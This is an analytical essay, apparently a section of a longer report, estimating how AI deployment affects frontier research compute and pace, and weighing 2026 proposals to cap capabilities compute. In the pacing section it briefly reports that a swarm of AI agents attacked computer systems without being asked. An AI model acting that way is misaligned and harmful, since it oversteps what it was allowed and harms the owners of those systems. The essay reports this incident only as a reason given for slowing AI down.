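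In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and put other projects aside for eight weeks, Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported. Their main example of a paused project was Sora, a video generator that OpenAI was also selling as a product. Some of the reassigned staff were therefore moving from one product to another, which makes the episode weaker evidence than it may seem that deployment takes staff from research.

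Revenue also lets a developer hire more people. According to Dina's figures, Anthropic's staff costs were $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 and three and a half times that a year later. Stock awards made up nearly two thirds of the 2026 total, and a rising valuation can make them more expensive even if the company hires no one. The total also includes sales and support staff, so it doesn't show how many researchers the company gained.

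Hiring advances the frontier less when the new researcher comes from another leading laboratory. Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages in 2025, and much of its recruitment moved experienced people between companies. The supply of such people, like the supply of chips, is limited in the short run. Over several years, high salaries can attract more people to the field, and coding agents can take over some of the engineering that researchers now do.

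## The size of each channel compared with research compute

This section compares the channels by how much research compute each one adds or removes in a year. No published study has done this for every channel, so the estimate below is an original calculation. It is rough, and several inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

The calculation concerns a developer that spends $25 billion a year on research compute, about what OpenAI's researchers would get in 2026 if the company split its compute evenly between research and customers. It compares that developer's research compute with what it would have had if no company had ever deployed AI models. Four quantities determine the answer:

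- f is the fraction of research money that depends on deployment.
- d is the cost of replacing the developer's user data, as a fraction of its spending on research compute.
- h is how many times as much computing a dollar buys because factories have made more chips.
- p is how many times as expensive computing is because customers compete for it.

research compute with deployment ÷ research compute without it = (1 + d) × h ÷ ((1 − f) × p)

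Customers and investors both pay for research, so f has two parts:

f = customers' part × chance that nobody else would have paid it + investors' part × chance that they would have stayed away without deployment

### Choosing the inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' part of research compute | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that nobody else would have paid it | 30% | 60% | 80% |
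| Investors' part of research compute | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that investors would have stayed away | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Yearly cost of replacing user data | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Computing per dollar, from larger production (h) | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Rise in computing prices due to deployment | 69% | 30% | 10% |

The customers' part comes from company accounts. OpenAI's serving surplus equalled about 60 percent of its research compute in 2025, but after other costs, its revenue covered none of that compute. The low case is halfway between zero and 60 percent. The high case is close to Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026, when revenue covered 88 percent of research compute after all other costs.

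The two chances are guesses, and the best way to check them is to see whether a developer could raise the research budget they imply without deployment. That budget is about $19 billion a year in the low case, $12 billion in the middle case and $5.5 billion in the high case. Google's parent was spending about $22 billion a year on mostly shared AI research in early 2026, and could have paid for it from advertising. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, had reportedly raised $3 billion in total by the spring of 2025. In the low case, the developer would need a backer about as rich as Google. In the high case, it would need investors willing to put in nearly twice Safe Superintelligence's total every year.

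For user data, the low case is the price of 10,000 of the most expensive coding tasks that developers buy. The high case is a fifth of the $10 billion or more that frontier developers were expected to spend on buying data in 2026. It assumes that five developers split this spending equally, and that replacing user data would cost one of them as much as all the data it already buys.

The hardware figures depend on how much of the saving from larger production reaches buyers. In the low case, chip companies keep all of it. In the middle case, servers are 16 percent cheaper, and in the high case they are 40 percent cheaper. The other costs of a data centre stay the same.

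The estimate for the price channel starts with the rise of about 30 percent in the cost of a GPU-hour in 2026, which means a dollar buys 23 percent less computing. But Epoch AI also reports that chips usually become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the same chip-hour would normally have become cheaper. The 2026 price was therefore about 69 percent above that trend (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). The low case assumes that deployment caused the whole gap, and the middle case assumes that it caused half of it, in proportional terms. The high case assumes that long contracts protected the developer from most of the increase.

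### Research compute gained and lost in a year

The first five rows show the yearly value of each effect by itself, in billions of dollars of research compute or its equivalent.

| Effect | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.3 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Outside capital | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| User data | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cheaper hardware | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Competition for chips | −10.2 | −5.8 | −2.3 |
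| All effects together | −7.4 | 11.1 | 20.7 |
| Research compute compared with no deployment | 0.77× | 1.8× | 5.8× |

The rows don't add up to the combined figure because the effects multiply. For instance, cheaper chips are worth more to a developer with a larger budget. Outside capital contributes least in the high case because customers' payments cover nearly all the spending.

In the middle case, deployment gives researchers 1.8 times as much compute as they would otherwise have. In the low case, it leaves them with 23 percent less. Money and data still raise research compute by about 30 percent in the low case, but a 30 percent price rise would cancel that gain, and the assumed rise is more than 60 percent.

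Most of the uncertainty is about who else would have provided the funding. Moving the four funding inputs from low to high, with the other inputs at their middle values, changes the result from 1.1 to 3.9 times. Doing the same for prices gives a range of 1.4 to 2.1, for hardware 1.6 to 2.1, and for user data 1.8 to 1.9. The calculation values user data only at its replacement cost, so the data would matter much more if it revealed failures that no contractor could reproduce at any price.

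The calculation leaves out researchers who move to product work and chips that product teams borrow in busy months, both of which would lower the result. It also covers only one developer, and if Google would have reached the same capabilities with advertising money, the frontier as a whole would gain less than this developer does.

### From computing to the pace of research

Having 1.8 times as much research compute does not make research 1.8 times as fast, because somebody still has to think of the experiments. Economists represent this with a production function, a formula that turns several inputs into one output. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a simple one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claim about the effect of its Mythos Preview model on its staff:

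pace of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If only compute rises 1.7-fold, the pace rises by a factor of 1.7^0.45, or about 1.27. Researchers would get that increase in compute if deployment made computing 40 percent cheaper and buyers received the entire saving.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how the pace changes under each exponent, with labour held constant.

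| Research compute | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.45 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77× (low case) | 0.93× | 0.89× | 0.83× |
| 1.7× (hardware example) | 1.17× | 1.27× | 1.45× |
| 1.8× (middle case) | 1.19× | 1.30× | 1.51× |
| 5.8× (high case) | 1.69× | 2.21× | 3.42× |

Greenblatt's best guess is that Mythos Preview was as useful to Anthropic's technical staff as working 1.55 times as fast. By the same formula, that makes algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast. If Greenblatt is right about both, the middle case for deployment is about as large as the benefit Anthropic's researchers got from their own best model in spring 2026.

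Anthropic's spending suggests that the exponent for compute may be higher than 0.45. A developer that could hire and rent freely at fixed prices would make the most progress by splitting its budget in proportion to the exponents, with 55 percent for labour and 45 percent for compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on all its staff and about $9.7 billion on compute. If at least half of that compute went to research, compute made up at least 74 percent of its spending on research staff and compute. But experienced researchers are scarce, so Anthropic may spend heavily on compute because it can't hire enough of the people it wants.

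Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to the growth of training runs. If training runs kept growing at their usual rate, the middle case would raise the overall pace by a factor of 1.2 (⅔ × 1.30 + ⅓), so twelve months of progress would take ten months.

### When labour changes too

Holding labour constant probably understates the effect of losing customers, because their money pays for researchers as well as chips. In the middle case, deployment roughly doubles the research budget. If it also doubled research labour, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast as without deployment, instead of 1.30 times.

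That is too generous, though, because Greenblatt's formula measures labour by how fast the existing staff work, and Greenblatt thinks doubling the number of staff is much less useful than doubling their speed. Some of the extra money also raises the salaries of people who would have done the same research anyway.

AI agents add research labour without this limit on hiring, which makes compute more valuable. If agents doubled the effective speed of a company's researchers and compute stayed the same, the pace of research would rise by a factor of 1.46. If compute doubled too, the pace would double. A company with capable agents therefore has a strong reason to spend its revenue on more experiments.

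*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this reasoning to reinterpret METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an AI evaluation organisation, attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased research compute in proportion to the help its staff got from AI, and that allowing for this lowers AI's share to under half. METR's original estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

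### When compute and labour can't replace each other

Greenblatt's formula lets extra compute make up for a shortage of researchers indefinitely, with shrinking gains. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function, in which a separate number sets how easily one input can replace the other:

pace = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on compute. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes like Greenblatt's. When ρ is negative, each input limits the other more strongly. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15 and notes that Epoch AI used −0.4.

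With ρ at −0.4 and a weight of 0.45 on compute, the pace is 1.28 instead of 1.30 in the middle case and 1.91 instead of 2.21 in the high case. Even unlimited compute would raise the pace only about 4.5-fold with the same researchers. The choice of function therefore matters little unless deployment has multiplied research compute several times over.

### A head start or faster growth

Under the production function, more compute speeds up progress for as long as the extra compute lasts. Greenblatt sets aside diminishing returns, but ideas may get harder to find as research advances. If they do, a one-time increase in compute might give a developer a head start without permanently speeding up its research.

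*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another way to convert compute into progress. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In the paper's model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability.

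On this view, how quickly research compute grows matters more than its level. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer with 1.8 times the compute it would otherwise have had is about five months ahead. In the high case it is about 15 months ahead, and in the low case it is two months behind.

But deployment probably built up this difference gradually. If it did so over the four years since ChatGPT's release, when research compute grew fourfold a year, then compute would have grown about 3.5-fold a year without deployment. Under this model, capability would have grown about 11 percent more slowly. The lead would keep widening as long as the two growth rates differed. A calculation for a single year can't show whether the rates will keep differing, because that depends on whether advertising companies and other backers could fund budgets that multiply every year.

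### Counting the same dollar twice

Counting the same dollar as both revenue and investor confidence overstates the importance of deployment. An extra dollar of Anthropic's revenue came with at most 47 cents of research compute and may also have added $1.75 to its share sale, but these shouldn't be added to get $2.22. Anthropic had not yet spent the $1.75, and research compute should be counted only once, whether it is paid for from revenue or from the share sale.

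The estimate avoids this by making customers' and investors' shares of research compute add up to 100 percent. An investor's dollar counts only when it pays for research, and only to the extent that deployment attracted it. If customers had paid more, investors would have needed to pay less.

For the same reason, training tasks and research chips that a developer buys with its revenue count only under revenue, not under user data or cheaper hardware.

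### How long each effect takes

The table treats all the effects as if they happened in the same year. But competition for chips can raise rents within months, while a new chip plant takes about three years. A customer's payment may not reach researchers for a year or more if the developer first has to sign a contract and wait for a data centre.

In a fast-growing company, even a short delay between earning a surplus and spending it on research makes a large difference. OpenAI's serving surplus of about $5 billion in 2025 equaled 60 percent of its research compute spending that year, but only 20 percent of the $25 billion it might spend in 2026. If customers pay 20 percent of the bill and investors pay the rest, the middle case falls from 1.8 to about 1.5 times. It doesn't fall further because some of the investors' money also depends on deployment.

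A study that measured only the first year of a surge in customers would find mostly the harm to research. A study that compared this year's research with this year's revenue could overstate the benefit, because investors and customers from earlier years had already paid for much of the computing.

### The next billion dollars

The combined estimate compares all deployment with none. It is a poor guide to what another $1 billion of deployment would add, because the first customers can contribute much more to research than the latest ones.

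Deployment as a whole lowers the cost of making chips far more than a further increase in deployment would. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent, and deployment accounts for 80 percent of that output, chips are 40 percent cheaper to produce than they would be without deployment. Increasing deployment by another tenth would add 8 percent to cumulative output and lower the cost by only 2.4 percent. The value of user data probably also levels off, at least for ordinary chat.

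An extra dollar of revenue may also add less to research than the average dollar if a developer already has plenty of cash, as Anthropic does. Added competition for chips, however, can do more harm than average when suppliers have sold out. If additional customers increase the research budget by 5 percent but also raise the price of compute by 5 percent, researchers can buy no more compute than before.

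The next dollar spent on deployment can occasionally have a larger effect than the average dollar. For example, a few large customers might persuade lenders to finance a new data centre. But multiplying the 1.8-fold estimate by a small change in deployment would be wrong whether the next dollar's effect is larger or smaller than average.

### How GATE represents reinvestment

Economists have built larger models in which AI pays for its own improvement. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is Epoch AI's simulation of how AI affects the world economy. It represents the cycle in four steps:

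1. Workers, machines and AI systems produce the world's output.
2. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and several investments, including chips, hardware research and software research.
3. The planner divides the resulting computing power between training AI and running it.
4. Better-trained AI can do more kinds of work, and running more copies gets more work done. Both raise output, so there is more to invest.

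In GATE, deployment supports later research by making the whole economy richer. The model has no AI companies, customers or investors, and a planner can spend any part of world output on AI, whoever earned it. It also leaves out training data and competition between developers, but it does make very rapid expansion more expensive, much as shortages did in 2026.

In the standard simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner invests 24 percent of world output in AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. Initial investment barely changes when the simulation includes an "R&D wedge" of 10, which makes the planner count much less of the benefit of research, as a company would if others could use its discoveries.

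Uncertainty had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho also made the planner believe there was a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both changes, initial investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. In GATE, the planner becomes more confident by seeing how many tasks AI can automate at each level of training compute. Early products reassured investors in a similar way, although the planner doesn't need paying customers.

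Even 15 percent of world output is many times the almost 1 percent that companies invested in AI chips and data centres in 2026. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, such as expected regulation and doubts about automating physical work, but say they can't identify the main one. GATE shows that reinvestment could be very powerful if a society chose it, but the model is a poor guide to how much research money would disappear if AI companies had no customers.

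### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on this approach, includes a loop in which better AI has more economic impact, attracts more investment and becomes better still.

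In the model, much of that investment speeds up once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. At that point the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and spending on hardware research grows by 17 percent a year instead of about 4 percent. Davidson says this faster growth could come from companies reinvesting their revenue or from impressive demonstrations attracting outside money, but doesn't model either in detail.

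AI deployment also raises training spending gradually, because automating more work increases world output, and training spending rises with output. If economic growth increases from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run grows about 4 percentage points faster. This effect is much smaller than the threefold annual growth after the wake-up, so the wake-up matters more at first.

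With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 5 years. Without any AI automation of research or the wider economy, it takes about 12. Most of that seven-year difference may come from AI doing research, so it doesn't measure how much customers' money matters. A simpler version without automation takes about 8 years. Davidson describes it as roughly a world in which nobody deploys AI and companies use it only for demonstrations. That version assumes investors would still increase their spending without seeing any revenue.

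Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of investment. Davidson's model forecasts full automation several years earlier than Bio Anchors, an older forecast that also relies on training compute. Faster growth in training spending accounts for about 2 years of the difference, and help from early AI systems accounts for about 6. In Davidson's model, a weaker response from investors could therefore delay full automation by roughly 2 years, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that response depends on deployment.

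The model could also understate the effect of losing revenue, because it leaves out the delay between developing AI and deploying it. With realistic delays, customers' money would arrive later, and a developer that relied on it would wait longer to pay for its next training run.

Davidson's model gives hardware research a much larger effect than the combined estimate does, with each doubling of cumulative research spending leading to about five doublings of computing per dollar. If deployment had raised that spending by only 10 percent, a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much computing, more than in the high case. An effect this strong is doubtful, because Nvidia has spent much more since 2016 without the price-performance of its chips improving any faster.

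## Whether moving compute from research to customers would slow progress

The effect of deployment on research became a policy question in 2026. Some people who want to slow AI down propose that developers move much of their compute from research to customers. But if deployment has nearly doubled researchers' compute, as the middle estimate suggests, serving more customers could undo part of the slowdown.

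### The call to slow down

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

By September Amodei thought the slowdown was already necessary. The reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) are that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators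 this access. The plan does not involve halting training.

Limiting the rate of progress requires a way to measure it. Days later Anthropic called for public measurements of how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. It expected its own figures, such as the July shares for safety and AI-driven work, to shift if developers coordinated. Wheatley quotes its view that compute "could be a critical lever in a future pacing effort".

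### Larsen and Dean's proposal

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean described a possible rule for this kind of disclosure. A developer would sort its logged computing jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows their example of a company that has not slowed down.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% |
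| Other customer traffic | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows make up the 66 percent that counts as advancing capabilities. In the version with pacing, that share falls to 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent, leaving 29 percent for everything else. The starting point is fairly close to Anthropic's position in the first half of 2026, when most of its compute went to research, according to Downing.

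Larsen and Dean count any research with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Customer traffic counts when the developer trains on it, or on a paraphrase of it. Each disclosure would include an estimated error rate and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that developers publish under a California law, then move them to financial reports or another channel with real legal liability.

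The AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter split in August, with at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code the company would publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities. Companies would also agree not to train on any customer data.

### Three premises

The case for reallocation depends on three claims:

1. Frontier progress slows when developers spend less compute on research.
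2. Serving customers contributes little to that progress.
3. Developers and auditors can tell research from serving.

The claim that cutting research compute would slow progress has good support, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 20 percent leaves researchers with 30 percent of the compute they would have had. By Greenblatt's formula, the same researchers would make algorithmic progress at 58 percent of their previous pace, or at 43 or 70 percent with the other exponents. The slowdown could be larger, because internal coding agents that work on capabilities also count towards the 20 percent, so a cap would reduce research labour as well as experiments. Tadepalli thinks research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute.

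Research is harder to tell apart from serving in borderline cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can track exactly which work improves capabilities. They prefer to count too much rather than too little, but ignore activities that use hardly any compute. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because companies would then gain nothing by moving compute to safety work or to customers. They also object because they think outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to withstand strong commercial pressure, but argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent.

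Feedback from deployment matters most for the claim that serving customers contributes little to progress. Larsen and Dean's rule handles user data fairly well. If about a tenth of customer traffic still fed into training after other traffic rose to 51 percent of compute, that tenth would take about 5 percent of all compute, a quarter of the capabilities allowance. A developer would have to give up experiments to keep learning from that much traffic. But a small, well-chosen part of the traffic could still be valuable, because the compute needed to serve a conversation is a poor guide to its value as training data.

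### Would the extra revenue undo the cap?

Revenue is a bigger problem for the proposal than user data. The developer in the example would increase the share of its compute used for ordinary customer traffic from 19 percent to 51 percent. If the added customers paid as much as the existing ones, the developer could buy many more chips.

Suppose a developer uses $40 billion of compute this year, about Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, and already expects $160 billion next year. Under the cap, another $12.8 billion of this year's compute goes to customers. Suppose each dollar of serving compute brings in $5, roughly what Anthropic earned if a third of its compute served customers. The developer then earns an extra $64 billion and spends all of it on compute.

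| Next year | No cap | Cap, no extra revenue | Cap, with extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $160 billion | $160 billion | $224 billion |
| Capabilities research | $106 billion | $32 billion | $45 billion |

Even on these generous assumptions, the extra revenue replaces only about a sixth of the lost research compute. To restore research compute to $106 billion under a 20 percent cap, the developer would need $528 billion of compute in total. It would have to add almost $6 of compute for each extra dollar of revenue, which it could do only if investors or lenders supplied most of the money.

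The real increase would probably be smaller. The shortages of 2026 suggest that some demand was unmet, but prices would fall if every leading developer suddenly offered 2.7 times as much. If prices fell by 63 percent, revenue would not rise at all. Slower research might also make investors less willing to pay for new chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists revenue, investment, talent and data among the things AI progress brings in, and a slowdown could reduce all of them.

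A cap on research's share of compute continues to limit research as revenue grows, because only 20 cents of each additional dollar spent on compute can go to capabilities. Research compute can still grow, though. At the growth rates in Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it would return to its level before the cap in about ten months at Anthropic and thirteen at OpenAI.

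Economists' models give different predictions for what happens next. In Greenblatt's formula, the capped developer progresses at 58 percent of the pace it would have had, so it falls further behind as long as the cap lasts. In the model that links the growth of AI's time horizon to the growth of compute, the developer returns to its old rate of progress and stays roughly a year behind. If the second model is more accurate, capping research at a fixed share of compute would cause only a one-time delay, and a longer slowdown would require capping the amount of research compute instead. For a fleet that quadruples every year, holding that amount constant would mean cutting research's share from 20 to 5 percent within a year.

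### A faster restart

The extra chips could also speed up research after the cap ends. In the example, the developer would have $224 billion of compute when the cap ended. If 66 percent went back to capabilities, researchers would have $148 billion, or 40 percent more than if there had never been a cap. AI Futures Project calls such spare compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could produce a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapses.

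Under Greenblatt's formula, 40 percent more compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 16 percent. A year under the cap would have set the developer back about five months, and catching up at that rate would take more than a year. But the formula probably understates how quickly the developer would catch up. The developer could use the larger fleet for a single training run immediately, researchers would have untested ideas waiting, and AI agents could use the returned compute to do more of the research.

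This problem is more serious the longer the restriction lasts. AI Futures Project expects a purely American slowdown to last about a year, which would leave less time for unused research capacity to build up than an international agreement lasting decades. Ending the cap gradually would also reduce the jump, if the companies were still willing to accept it.

### What a delay is worth

Supporters of pacing can accept that some rebound would occur and still want the delay. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, so he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

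This makes the timing of the delay as important as its length. AI Futures Project admits that a constant research share would create most of its delay while AI capabilities are relatively low. The group would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with safety research. Its members agree on slowing down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether doing so now would help.

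Competition with China limits how long the United States can delay progress by acting alone. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks Chinese developers would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn so much from American models and methods. A slowdown could also delay medical advances, regardless of what China does. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and some patients may die if those cures arrive a year later.

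Regulators could also limit results directly. Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but noted drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Such a limit would cover improvements in pretraining whether customers, investors or advertisers had paid for them, but not gains from reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project would combine the two approaches by measuring capabilities and adjusting the compute shares if progress was faster than intended.

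### Should safety-minded developers release leading products?

Larsen and Dean want developers to devote more compute to products. Many people worried about AI risk had earlier wanted safety-minded companies to be more reluctant to release products, at least when those products were the best available. They feared that such releases would attract money to the field and push rivals to move faster.

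Anthropic initially showed some of this reluctance. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and said it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. Some people thought the company had promised never to meaningfully advance the frontier with a release.

The release of Claude 3 in March 2024 put that understanding in doubt, because the largest version beat GPT-4 on many of the benchmarks Anthropic published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June and solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38 percent for the best Claude 3 model. Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word, or had at least let people believe something that suited the company. One person who asked Anthropic reported that the company denied having any policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed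 Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art.

Defenders pointed out that these were small steps compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also thought it reasonable that Anthropic's safety policy based release decisions on the harm a model could do rather than on what rivals had released. A company that promised only to stay behind its competitors could still release a dangerous model if they did so first. However, the policy required a full set of safety tests only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for better methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below that threshold despite its large gain in coding, and some critics concluded that the threshold was too high. A cap on research compute has a similar weakness, since capability can rise quickly even when compute does not.

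Amodei gives a broader defence of releasing leading products in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It rests on a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei says this works better for a company in the lead, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

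### After the 2024 releases

Anthropic's later growth supports much of what the critics feared. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to You and Bye. This revenue came to cover most of its research compute. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, but METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

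It is much less clear how far the 2024 releases advanced the frontier as a whole. If Anthropic had held its models back, some of its customers would have paid OpenAI or Google, which would also have spent part of the money on research. You and Bye note that Anthropic's growth partly reflects the fact that it overtook OpenAI. But the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Anthropic therefore did more than take customers from its main rival, although a better OpenAI product might have attracted many of the new customers anyway.

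There is also some evidence for the Race to the Top. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and a White House accord later recommended measures similar to the outside evaluation that Anthropic had accepted. A small laboratory with no leading product would probably have had less influence. So far this influence has increased outside scrutiny more than it has slowed research, and in his November essay Amodei still calls for legislation to include a speed limit.

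Critics also distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), credits the company with costly stands on safety but says its very good models are "not entirely a good thing".

Anthropic would have lost customers in 2024 if it had withheld its best model, and its rivals were free to spend that revenue on research. If every leading developer had to limit capabilities research to 20 percent of its compute, customers who switched companies would move much less money into research.
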